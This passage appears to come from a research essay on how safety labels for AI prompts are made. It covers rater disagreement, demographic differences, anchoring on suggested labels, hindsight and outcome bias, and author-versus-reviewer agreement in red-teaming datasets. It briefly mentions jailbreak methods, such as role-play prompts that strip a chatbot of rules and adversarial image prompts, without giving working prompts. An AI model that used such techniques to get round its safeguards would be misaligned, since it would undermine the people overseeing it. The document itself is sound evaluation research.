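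Stored messages about self-harm are especially hard to label because much depends on the writer, whom nobody can reach. For VEILED-SH, Tan and colleagues showed practitioners each message with its setting, such as a support chat or a search box, and a short description of an invented writer. Experts who reviewed the labels beforehand stressed that a single message often leaves the situation uncertain and that the right response may be a follow-up question. The practitioners agreed only moderately on when to ask one, with an AC1 of 0.392 among peer supporters and 0.436 among clinicians. Tan and colleagues didn't collect labels without the added context, so these figures don't measure how much it helped.

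A panel labelling archived prompts can't ask the writers what they meant, and adding raters doesn't provide that information. If four out of five people who send a certain message are joking, a large, well-calibrated panel will label it harmless every time, including when the sender is serious. Teams can show raters the surrounding conversation or let them answer that they can't tell, as Tan and colleagues did with an "unknown" label for the writer's motive.

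### Where experts agree

In a study by Tan and colleagues, three peer supporters and three clinicians in Singapore each labelled the same 30 messages. They chose labels for what the writer was going through and for how an AI system should respond. The table gives the AC1 within each group for some of these labels.

| Label | Peer supporters | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless or figurative language | 0.771 | 0.913 |
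| Emotional distress | 0.534 | 0.248 |
| Suicidal intent | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| Response should offer support | 0.540 | 0.446 |
| Response should give advice | 0.069 | 0.349 |

The peer supporters agreed closely about suicidal intent, but their agreement about whether to give advice was little better than chance. Agreement among the same people on the same messages can therefore vary with the question they are asked.

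The figure for suicidal intent may overstate agreement, because AC1 stays high when a label is rare. Tan and colleagues later built automated imitations of the six practitioners, which found suicidal intent in roughly 10% of the full dataset. If the practitioners used the label as rarely on the 30 test messages, each would have applied it to about three of them. An AC1 of 0.898 would then mean that two practitioners typically disagreed on two or three messages, so they would mostly have agreed on messages without suicidal intent.

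The clinicians agreed with each other more than the peer supporters did about advice, but much less about emotional distress. Each group had three people, so one unusual clinician could account for the lower agreement about distress. Practitioners were also told in their instructions that there was no right answer and that "disagreement is the signal we're after", which may have lowered agreement throughout.

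Enlarging a panel of non-experts doesn't fill gaps in knowledge that they all share. Tan and colleagues' reviewers mentioned that some young people write "sewer slide" for suicide. One rater who has seen the phrase will recognise it, even where fifty who haven't would probably all miss it. Adding experts helps when their field has a settled answer, but peer supporters disagree about whether to give advice, and a larger group of them would mainly show how evenly they are split.

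### Differences between groups

People may also disagree because they have different values or because some have experienced the harm in question. DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, addressed this by recruiting raters from varied backgrounds. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to images in *Whose View of Safety?*, with a dataset called DIVE. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 pairs of a prompt and a generated image, so each pair received about 32 ratings.

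Overall agreement beyond chance was only 0.24. The team prioritised pairs on which earlier raters had split evenly, so agreement would probably have been higher on ordinary material.

Demographic differences between raters explain little of this disagreement. When raters scored how harmful they themselves found an image, the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.50 means no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, the largest difference between any two ethnic groups. For raters aged 18 to 27 compared with those aged 44 and over, the probability was 0.503. All three differences were statistically significant, but with almost 32,000 responses even a trivial difference can be.

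Members of the same demographic group didn't agree much with each other either. The most cohesive group by age and ethnicity was Black raters aged 18 to 27, who agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as with everyone else. If their agreement with outsiders was near the overall 0.24, their agreement with each other was only about 0.33. So most of the disagreement in DIVE seems to be between people of similar age, gender and ethnicity.

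Small differences can still change a label when opinion is close to evenly split. Rastogi and colleagues simulated the small panels that evaluators typically use by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 pairs in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that panels of other people would probably have passed. An evaluator who tests for bias would notice a change of that size.

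Raters from different groups also differ less when they judge on behalf of others than when they judge for themselves. Wang and colleagues, who analysed the same ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, report average scores for harm to the rater of 1.09 among Black raters and 0.70 among White raters. When the question was how harmful others would find the image, the averages were 1.23 and 1.04, so the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.19. The gap between women and men fell from 0.21 to 0.08.

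As a panel grows, its average rating approaches the average view of the people it recruits from. A team that wants to know how a particular group would see a prompt has to recruit from that group, however many raters it has from elsewhere.

### Reasons that a form hides

Raters can give the same rating for unrelated reasons. DIVE's raters could add a comment to each rating, and Wang and colleagues analysed the 5,372 comments. Many of the reasons did not fit the task's categories of bias, sexual content and violence.

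Some raters judged the quality of the drawing. One saw a distorted face as a technical fault and called the image harmless, while another thought a distorted face in a different image showed pain. Others judged the prompt, although they were told to focus on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Words for fear appeared in 233 comments, including some about images the raters had marked as not harmful. Another 168 comments expressed confusion.

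A panel that labels text won't see distorted faces, but if it sees a model's response next to the prompt, as in WildGuardTest, it can mistakenly judge the prompt by the response. The DIVE comments suggest that some raters will confuse the two regardless of the instructions, and if the form records only the final label, researchers can't tell which raters did.

We can't tell from the comments how common each reason was among all raters, because a third of the raters left no comments and the 90 who commented most wrote more than 20 each, at least 35% of the total. Still, a team could learn from even a few dozen comments in a pilot that its raters are answering a different question from the one it meant to ask.

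### Suggested labels

Raters who see a suggested label tend to accept it. Schroeder and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment in which crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, with five workers on each excerpt. A control group saw only the text. The other workers also saw labels from GPT-4, shown as a plain list of suggested tags, a list attributed to AI, or options already highlighted in the form. The team repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

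Workers who saw suggestions spent between 66 and 91 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for the New York control group, partly because they had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident, and they accepted so many of the suggestions that the distribution of labels changed significantly.

When the team tested the models against the assisted labels, the models' measured performance rose significantly. This was because the models' own suggestions had shifted the labels towards their answers, not because the models had become better at the task.

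The experiment concerned themes of conversation, not harm, and the size of the effect may differ for prompts. But the same mechanism could affect any retrospective panel, because stored prompts often carry an old label or a filter's verdict. Adding raters makes the problem worse in one respect, because if they all see the same suggestion, their errors move in the same direction, which raises agreement and makes the labels look more reliable. Hiding the suggestions prevents this without reducing accuracy. A team that can't avoid suggestions should at least make them easy to reject. In another of Beck's studies, people were less likely to correct a label they believed came from AI when they had to enter the right value themselves.

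### Changes over time

Beck and colleagues found that people became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through a labelling task. If all raters read the prompts in the same order, the last ones get slightly more lenient labels, and adding raters won't correct this. Shuffling the order separately for each rater spreads the effect evenly over the prompts.

Replacing the panel between two rounds of labelling can distort the comparison more. In the first phase of their study, Ford and colleagues had 17 annotators rate four models' responses to 726 adversarial prompts. In the second, 12 annotators rated the responses of the models' successors to the same prompts. The attack success rate rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ford and colleagues conclude that the safety of both model families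 had drifted.

The published rating counts make the conclusion look less certain, especially for GPT.

| Share of ratings | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all harmful | 80.8% | 73.4% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| Mildly harmful | 4.0% | 13.9% | 4.9% | 11.0% |
| Moderately harmful or worse | 15.2% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 8.2% |

The increase for GPT comes entirely from the "mildly harmful" grade, which raters found hard to distinguish from "not at all harmful". The share of more serious ratings fell. For Claude, more serious ratings also increased, but by much less than mild ones.

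The second panel may have been readier to call a response mildly harmful, but not for every model, since the share of mild ratings for the Qwen models fell slightly, from 7.8% to 7.0%. The type of response had also changed. Raters classed the response as a stock refusal in 62.8% of GPT-4o's ratings, compared with 0.4% of GPT-5's. Unlike a flat refusal, a cautious answer may contain a sentence that someone finds mildly harmful.

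The statistical analysis can't fully separate these explanations. It estimates how strict each annotator is, which works well when the same person has rated both models being compared. Apparently nobody rated both GPT-4o and GPT-5, because the analysis of refusals lists 29 participants, the sum of the two panels. Comparing these models therefore means assuming that the two panels were random draws from the same population. The analysis does account for chance differences between the panels, so the standard error for this comparison is 0.24, compared with 0.06 for two models that the first panel rated. It doesn't account for changes between phases in how annotators were trained or in what people consider harmful.

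Larger panels in both phases would reduce the effect of which raters happen to be chosen, but not the other problems. Ford and colleagues could have measured the difference between the panels by giving the second one a few hundred responses from the first phase, mixed in with the new ones. A team that labels prompts in two rounds can do the same. It also needs to keep the policy fixed, or relabel the old prompts under the new policy, because a new definition can change many labels on its own, as Berlin and Swanda's comparison showed.

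### Is disagreement an error?

Researchers who build safety datasets are divided on what to do with the disagreement that remains. Beck describes two aims of labelling. In objective tasks, researchers want to find the true label and treat disagreement as error. In subjective tasks, they assume that people can have good reasons to see the same item differently, and they want to record those differences.

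Treating disagreement as error makes most sense when a written policy is supposed to decide the answer. If a company suspends a user's account, the user can reasonably expect that another moderator would have made the same decision. Many disagreements are also plainly mistakes. An annotator may misread a prompt or rate the same request both 0 and 100, and we can't learn from such ratings whom the prompt would harm.

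The argument for treating disagreement as information is that a majority can outvote the raters who know most about a harm. Rastogi and colleagues compared their large panel with raters trained in a safety policy and with two automatic classifiers. Measured against the panel, all three missed a large share of the images that showed bias. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which used the higher of each panel member's two harm ratings and so made the panel stricter. The team had no demographic data on the trained raters, so it couldn't tell whether their training or their backgrounds made them more lenient.

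Tan and colleagues scored the same responses from GPT 5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, separately against an automated imitation of each peer supporter. The share of responses that met every requirement ranged from 64.8% to 90.5%. Much of this spread arose because some imitations included more requirements than others. When the team instead measured the share of requirements met, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 25.7 to 10.7 points. The imitations were also based on only 30 messages and reproduced the practitioners' disagreements imperfectly. Even so, a developer who saw only a score based on a single reference label would not know how much it depended on the choice of practitioner.

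Ghafouri and colleagues object to both camps because both assume that raters hold an opinion. They advise testing that assumption before deciding how to combine the answers. This seems right and takes little work, since repeating a few prompts can show whether a dissenting rater would dissent again.

Whether to reduce disagreement or keep it should depend on what the labels are for. Someone testing a filter against a written policy should treat disagreement as error and reduce it with clearer definitions, training and enough raters for a majority vote to correct occasional mistakes. If trained raters still split on a prompt, the policy probably doesn't cover it. Someone deciding what the policy should be, or whether a chatbot suits a particular group of users, needs to keep the disagreement and know who the raters are. That takes many more than three raters per prompt, because a two-to-one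 vote could reflect a real division of opinion or one rater's mistake.

Tests of over-refusal count every refusal of a "harmless" prompt as a fault, which is unfair if a third of careful raters consider the prompt harmful. It is better to score such prompts separately than to let a narrow majority of raters decide whether the model should have answered.

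## Does knowing the outcome change the label?

Suppose the five raters of the earlier request, which asked which household cleaning products give off a dangerous gas when mixed, learn before they vote that the sender later poisoned a relative. More of them will probably call the request harmful. Their reasons may be good or bad, but because they have all heard the same news, their labels will tend to move in the same direction, and a larger panel won't correct any resulting error.

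The poisoning is evidence of what the sender wanted, so raters labelling intent should consider it. They show hindsight bias if they conclude that anyone who read the request at the time should have foreseen the crime. Raters may also accept that nobody could have foreseen the crime and still think worse of the moderator who let the request through. This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew.

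### When an outcome is evidence

Baron and Hershey explain in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that it is reasonable to use an outcome to judge a decision when the decision-maker had information that the judge lacks. For example, someone who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed can reasonably suspect that somebody made a bad decision. The outcome is more informative when decision-makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew. But once the judge has all the facts that the decision-maker had, the outcome is irrelevant to the quality of the decision.

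Unlike the moderator, the writer of a stored prompt knew what the request was for, so a panel can learn something about intent from a later crime even if it has the complete file. The crime can't show that the moderator misread the file, provided the panel has the same file and can judge for itself. It is also weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because someone can ask an innocent question in June and form a plan in December.

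### Hindsight bias in the laboratory

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the classic 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One passage was about a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of them received false information.

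Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who were also told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The estimate for a Gurka victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who were told, wrongly, that the Gurkas had won. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times using four events, and in all 24 comparisons of this kind, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, or roughly a doubling of the odds.

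The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one run, students rated the relevance of this fact on a seven-point scale at 4.28 when told no outcome, 5.78 when told the British had won and 4.11 when told the Gurkas had won. Raters who know about a poisoning might likewise notice the mention of dangerous gas in a conversation and overlook the mention of a bathroom that smells of chlorine.

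Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the other two experiments, students who knew an outcome had to answer as if they didn't know it, or guess how students who didn't know it had answered.

| What students had to estimate | Average rise for the reported outcome | Reported outcomes that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the light of the passage | 10.8 points | 24 of 24 |
| Their own answer if they had not known | 9.2 points | 13 of 16 |
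| Other students' answers without knowing | 8.7 points | 14 of 16 |

Neither of the lower figures differs significantly from 10.8. Fischhoff infers that people either don't notice how knowing the outcome affects their judgement or can't undo the effect. Telling labellers to judge a prompt "as if you didn't know what happened" is therefore weak protection against this bias.

People's memories of their own judgements shift too. Before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the probability of events such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. So a moderator's account, given after a crime, of how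 worrying a message seemed when it arrived can't replace a prospective label, which has to be recorded at the time.

Delay alone does not seem to cause the bias. Fischhoff mentions five further experiments in which changing when the possible outcomes were set did not affect how likely people thought they were. If the same is true of prompts, raters who read a prompt two years late without knowing its outcome have no hindsight bias to correct.

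Some of the shift in the first experiment could also reflect real learning. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four indistinguishable struggles, two of which the Gurkas won. If the Gurkas win a fifth, the judge can properly raise the estimate above 50%. A team that follows up hundreds of similar requests can likewise use the outcomes to judge the next one. Fischhoff admits that nobody can say what the right probability for a unique war was, so the students may not have been wrong to change their estimates. The experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome is better evidence of error, because Fischhoff could compare their answers with those of students who hadn't known it.

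Later attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again. The atlas records the other two as failures, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded from one of them that the original has low replicability. We therefore should not assume that the same 10.8 points would apply to prompts.

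Whether a shift in a rater's estimate of the probability of harm changes the label depends on how close the estimate was to the threshold. Suppose raters call a prompt harmful when they think harm is at least as likely as not. If learning of a harmful outcome doubles the odds they assign, everyone who would otherwise have put the probability between a third and a half will change their label. Someone who would have said 10% will say 18%, and their label will stay the same. The effect on labels would therefore be largest for borderline prompts, which are often the reason for convening a panel.

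### Sound decisions with bad results

Baron and Hershey tested whether an outcome affects people's view of a decision even when they are told the odds. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

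Each student rated both versions of every case, spaced apart in the sequence. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. The two ratings were equal in 46.4% of pairs, the successful decision scored higher in 44.3%, and the unsuccessful one scored higher in 9.3%.

Medical stories leave room for doubt about what the physician knew, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles. A man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's outcome affected ratings even when he turned it down. Students rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid off.

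Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether they should have taken the outcome into account, and seven said no. Four of the eight also said they hadn't done so, yet they rated decisions between 0.29 and 1.43 points higher when the outcome was a success. These groups are tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 online participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They did not have each person rate both versions, and they again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

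Outcome bias affects how people judge decisions, so it is a greater risk for some labels than for others. The risk is greater when a panel judges whether a moderator was right to let a prompt through, or whether a model should have answered it, which is a common question in tests of over-refusal. It is smaller when the panel judges only whether a prompt mentions a weapon, because that doesn't involve evaluating anyone's decision.

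### Judging professionals

In medicine, reviewers who judge whether a colleague gave proper care usually know how the patient fared. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had suffered a temporary or a permanent injury. The team wrote a second version of each case, keeping the care identical but making a temporary injury permanent or a permanent one temporary. The reviewers, who didn't know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

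When the injury changed from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points. The opposite change raised it by 28 points. Severity had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs.

These effects are large, and they appeared among specialists judging their own field. All the cases ended badly, so the experiment didn't even compare harm with no harm. However, the reviewers relied on their personal sense of what was reasonable and prudent. A prompt panel with a detailed written policy has less room to be swayed by the outcome, although the experiment can't show how much less.

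A therapist deciding whether a patient's words signal violence is in a position closer to a moderator's. Under the American court ruling *Tarasoff*, a therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous must take steps to protect potential victims. Labine and Labine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, gave 297 community residents accounts of such cases. The patient became violent in some accounts and did not in others, and the rest gave no outcome. Respondents who read that the patient became violent rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable, and were more likely to find the therapist negligent.

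The finding of negligence could have come from either bias. Respondents may have blamed the therapist because the violence seemed predictable, or simply because someone got hurt. The distinction matters less for a panel, because both biases make an earlier reader look careless.

Labine and Labine compare their results with an estimate from a 1991 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham. It estimated that as many as 18% to 27% of observers may change their decision when they know that an event has occurred and the task is unfamiliar to them. The share of panel labels that change could be much higher or lower, depending on how the votes would otherwise have split. Suppose that news of harm gives each vote for "harmless" an independent 20% chance of switching to "harmful". A panel of five that would have voted three to two for "harmless" would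 then reverse its label 49% of the time, and a panel that would have voted unanimously for "harmless" would reverse it about 6% of the time.

A 2016 study by Oeberst and Goeckenjan found hindsight bias in judges' assessments of negligence too, even though judges have professional experience with the standard that most community residents lack. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises the study.

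### How outcomes reach a prompt panel

Raters who see a model's reply next to the prompt, as the WildGuardTest raters did, can tell whether the request "worked" even if nobody tells them the outcome. Since models differ in what they refuse, the same prompt may look more or less dangerous depending on which model's reply the raters see.

Raters who see a note that the platform banned the account learn that an earlier reviewer found a breach. The note works like a suggested label, which raters tend to accept. The ban may also have been for other messages that the panel can't see.

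Knowledge of attack techniques is harder to classify. When chatbots were new, a long prompt telling one to play a character with no rules could pass for a game. Raters who recognise the technique today are right to call it an attack, and a team testing a current filter will want that label. But the label doesn't show that a reviewer in early 2023 should have recognised the technique.

Raters can infer the expected label from a dataset's name. The name AdvBench implies adversarial prompts, and raters who know they are reading ToxicChat may expect toxicity, although most of its prompts are harmless. Knowing why the prompts were chosen can have the same effect. If raters hear that a company is reviewing 20 conversations because of a lawsuit, they will assume something went wrong in most of them.

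A detail in the text, such as a town or an unusual weapon, can remind raters of a crime they saw in the news. Teams can mask names, but raters may still recognise a well-known case.

It is harder to keep the outcome from a language model judge than from a person who hasn't read the news. A model trained after the crime may have learned about it from its training data, and leaving the outcome out of the instructions doesn't remove that knowledge. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a related leak in search systems in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*. To estimate what a system could have found on a past date, researchers may freeze its document collection at that date, but the system may still have a memory of searches users made later. When the team let the system use those later searches and changed nothing else, the share of relevant items among its first 100 results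 rose by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues can check the date of every memory entry their system uses, but this check does not cover what a model learned in training. Checking a panel's files in the same way would not reveal what a language-model judge already knows. The safest choice is a model whose training data ended before the event.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In February 2026, shootings took place in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The person identified as the attacker had used a ChatGPT account that OpenAI banned in June 2025. According to press reports, OpenAI staff had read the user's messages that June and disagreed about whether to alert the police.

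OpenAI said in a letter written after the shootings that the messages fell short of its threshold for a referral. Unless that explanation comes from notes made in June, it is a recollection and may have shifted, as did the memories of people who made predictions about Nixon's trips. OpenAI also has an interest in the answer. Claims in lawsuits that staff should have recognised the danger need the same caution, because the people making them know what happened in February and the claims are allegations until a court rules on them.

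The shootings give people who haven't seen the messages reasonable grounds to suspect a mistake and demand an inquiry. By Baron and Hershey's reasoning, OpenAI's stake in the matter strengthens those grounds. But a panel that can read everything the staff read has to judge the decision on the messages, and the shootings give it no further reason to find fault.

Such a panel could find, without contradicting itself, that the user already intended violence in June, that the messages broke the usage policies, that they fell short of the threshold for a referral, and that the threshold was too high. If a company lowers its threshold after a crime, the same messages may qualify for a referral under the new rule, but this doesn't mean staff misapplied the old one.

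A panel can't work out the original reviewers' error rate from one case chosen for its outcome. Suppose the reviewers had seen 1,000 accounts with equally worrying messages and referred none of them to the police. If one of the 1,000 users went on to attack someone, the reviewers missed one attacker and spared 999 people an unfounded report. If 200 did, the reviewers missed 200 attackers. The same account could have made the news in either situation, so a panel that studies only that account can't tell which situation occurred.

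To estimate the error rate, someone would have to sample from all the accounts reviewers considered and find out what happened afterwards. Even then, the referred accounts would be hard to score. A referral can prevent an attack, so the absence of violence doesn't prove that the referral was a false alarm.

### A test on prompts

The experiments by Fischhoff, Baron and Hershey, Caplan and colleagues, and Labine and Labine are about wars, gambles, patients and therapists. An experiment on prompts could borrow its three conditions from Labine and Labine. A team would choose perhaps 60 prompts on which earlier raters disagreed and write three sentences to go with each: one saying that the sender later hurt someone, one saying that the sender later did something innocent, such as passing a chemistry exam, and one giving a neutral fact, such as the length of the conversation. Each rater would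 see every prompt once, with one of its three sentences chosen at random.

The raters would answer three questions about each prompt: whether it breaks a written policy, what the writer probably wanted, and how likely harm would have seemed to a careful reader when the prompt arrived. Knowing the outcome should not change the first answer if the policy covers only the prompt's wording and subject. A change in the second answer isn't necessarily a bias, because raters who believe the sentence about the outcome have learned something about the writer. A change in the third answer is a bias, because the earlier reader couldn't have known the outcome.

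The team should compare each outcome with the neutral sentence separately, because news of an innocent outcome may make a prompt look safer than it did on arrival, which would be just as much of a problem for an evaluation. The team would need nearly 400 independent ratings per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful labels from 50% to 60%. It would need more if each rater contributes many ratings. Some of the outcomes would be invented, as they were in Fischhoff's experiments, so the team would have to tell the raters this afterwards.

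The test would be cheaper and more precise with language-model judges. The same model can judge all three versions of a prompt in separate sessions with no memory of the others, which no person can do. Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison when they gave their system the same query twice and varied only its access to later information. The team running the test would still have to repeat each judgement several times, because a model's answers can vary between runs.

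### Protecting raters from hindsight

Blinding is the surest remedy because an outcome can't influence raters who don't know it. But it also removes any legitimate evidence the outcome provides about the writer's intent. To keep that evidence, the team can have raters commit to a label before they learn the outcome, then give a second label for intent once they know it. If the team stores both labels, later users can choose the one that fits their purpose.

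Raters can be limited to what was available at the time only if every message, classifier score and staff note in a file has the date on which the original reviewer could have seen it. Deleting the last entry is not enough. In Zhou and colleagues' system, a memory assembled years later is acceptable if every entry has such a date and those after the cutoff are left out. A single entry from after the cutoff makes the run invalid, however small its effect on the average. Panels should apply a similarly strict rule to their files.

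Sometimes the original reviewer knew things that nobody recorded, such as what a colleague said about the account. The panel then knows less than the reviewer did, and the outcome becomes a relevant clue again. The panel should then say that it can't judge the decision, an option Caplan and colleagues gave their reviewers.

Adding similar cases that led to no harm stops raters from assuming that every prompt in the pool ended badly. The team has to choose these cases by what reviewers could see when the prompts arrived, such as the same classifier score and policy category, not by how innocent they look now. The extra cases also test the panel's judgment. For example, a panel has shown little ability to pick out a user who later attacked someone if it would have referred that user's account to the police along with 30 of 49 similar accounts whose users did nothing.

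Raters who can't avoid knowing the outcome, because the case was widely reported, could argue for a different outcome before they vote. Fischhoff's explanation of hindsight bias gives some reason to expect this to help. He proposed that people fit the outcome into what they know of the events and then find it hard to imagine a different one. Outcome bias may be harder to reduce. Baron and Hershey tested whether outcomes affect ratings by drawing attention to arguments for or against a decision. In their second experiment, they found such an effect when physicians decided on surgery, but not when patients decided or when the choice was about a diagnostic test. Ratings followed the outcome in all three situations, so a more balanced set of arguments would probably not remove all of the bias.

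A team can also ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on what happened later. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted to monitor psychological harm from chatbots. Such harm may develop over many conversations and depends on the user's circumstances, so they instead labelled eight kinds of behaviour visible in a single response, such as a chatbot's claim to be conscious. They fixed the definitions before building their detectors. Labels from language models matched those of one human annotator on 92.4% of 2,959 judgements, but with a single annotator and a sample chosen to include many rare cases, this figure doesn't show how accurate the labels are in general.

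Whether a chatbot claimed to be conscious doesn't depend on what later happened to the user. But a label recording that claim can't show whether anyone came to harm, and Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating a single detection as proof of harm. Raters of stored prompts could similarly record whether a message names a target, a date or a method, and estimate the danger in a separate answer.

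## Are panel labels more reliable than prospective ones?

Nobody has shown whether panel labels are more reliable than prospective ones, because in every available comparison the people who labelled late also differed from those who labelled early in role, information or task. The comparisons still show which labels tend to conflict and, in some cases, why.

Agreement figures can't settle the question either, because a lone author or moderator has none to set against the panel's kappa.

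### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give early and late labellers the same prompts, question, policy and information, and change only the date of labelling. It should draw the labellers from one pool and randomly assign each one to the early or late group, so that nobody can remember an earlier answer. The late group should see the file as it stood when the prompt arrived, without the early labels or any later news.

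The two methods must also use the same number of labels per prompt. If one moderator's label is compared with the majority vote of five raters, the majority can correct individual mistakes regardless of when the raters label the prompt. Five moderators could do the same on the day the prompt arrives.

A company could run such a test on 400 incoming prompts by collecting two independent labels for each prompt on the day it arrives and two more six months later. It would then compare how often the two early labels agree, the two late labels agree, and an early label agrees with a late one. If delay makes labels noisier, the late labels will agree with each other less than the early ones do. If labels agree well within each period but not between periods, people are judging something different at the later date, even though the question is the same. With agreement near 80%, the company would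 have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of eight points.

This would measure only reliability. To find out which labels are more often right, the company would also need evidence from outside both groups, such as a ruling by the policy's authors or an honest account from the person who wrote the prompt.

The closest existing design comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Instructions Before Actions*, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026) recorded the directions that a navigation app and a passenger gave before each turn. Four people later annotated the videos, when they could see which way the car had gone. Analysis of these annotations is still pending. One planned check would cut each video off at the moment of the original instruction to test whether the later annotation could have been justified without seeing the turn. A prompt panel could use a similar check, with a second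 group reading only what existed when the prompt arrived.

The two prospective sources have differed widely in the results so far. On 87 manoeuvres that both announced, the app named the road 93.1% of the time and the passenger 1.1%. The passenger used words like "here" or "now" in 43.7% of cases and the app in 1.1%. Both spoke well before the turn, with a median lead of 22.8 seconds for the passenger and 24.7 for the app. Differences between the passenger's instructions and the later annotations could therefore also come from the speaker rather than the timing. To isolate timing, the passenger would also have to annotate the videos afterwards.

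### Attackers and reviewers

Ganguli and colleagues come closest to comparing author labels with panel labels in safety testing. They drew a random sample of 1,000 attack conversations, 500 from each of two versions of their largest model. Three reviewers read each conversation and rated how successfully the attacker had made the model say something bad, using the same 0-to-4 scale the attacker had used.

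| Raters | Scale | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Author and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Author and three reviewers | Success or failure | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success or failure | 0.55 |

Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of the grades, so a disagreement between 3 and 4 counts as much as one between 0 and 4. This partly explains why the first figure is low. On the two-way scale, ratings of 3 and 4 count as success and lower ratings as failure.

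The other two figures give a rough estimate of how well authors agreed with reviewers. Four raters form six pairs, three of which include the author. If all four raters called about the same share of attacks successful, the four-rater kappa of 0.49 is the average of the six pairwise kappas. The three reviewer-only pairs average 0.55, so the three pairs with the author would average about 0.43.

It would be easy to conclude that authors are less reliable than reviewers, but the gap has another possible explanation. If the raters' errors are unrelated and they use the labels at similar rates, then approximately

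author–reviewer kappa = c × √(a × r)

where r is the reviewers' agreement with each other (0.55), a is the agreement an author would reach with an independent repeat of the same rating, and c is how closely authors and reviewers are judging the same thing. If they judge exactly the same thing, c is 1 and a comes out at about 0.34, so the authors are much noisier than the reviewers. If the authors are perfectly consistent, a is 1 and c comes out at about 0.58, so the two groups are judging fairly different things. The published figures fit both cases. Repeat ratings from the authors would have helped to tell them apart.

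Authors and reviewers had reasons to judge differently. Each author had described a plan before the attack, had picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn, and had a stake in the result, while a reviewer read a finished transcript. Most of the 324 authors came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, while all the reviewers came from Upwork, a platform for freelancers. About 50 authors produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the habits of a few people strongly affect the author ratings.

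The reviewers' agreement of 0.55 may also overstate how much they would have agreed independently, because they could ask questions and swap examples in a shared chat channel. They could also skip a conversation after previewing the text, so the most disturbing ones may have received fewer ratings.

Even a clear result would apply only indirectly to prompts, because the ratings measure how successful an attack was, not how harmful a prompt is. Judging some attacks also required knowledge that both groups may have lacked. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their crowdworkers could judge whether a recipe for methamphetamine would work. If raters couldn't judge this, their agreement would be weak evidence that their ratings were correct.

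### Submitters and professional raters

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round of a 2023 public competition to find harmless-seeming prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. In that round, 88 people submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs. Fourteen professional raters with safety training checked the submissions, with five raters per pair. They answered the same questions as the submitters about the type of attack, the type of harm and the groups targeted, and also rated the safety of the prompt.

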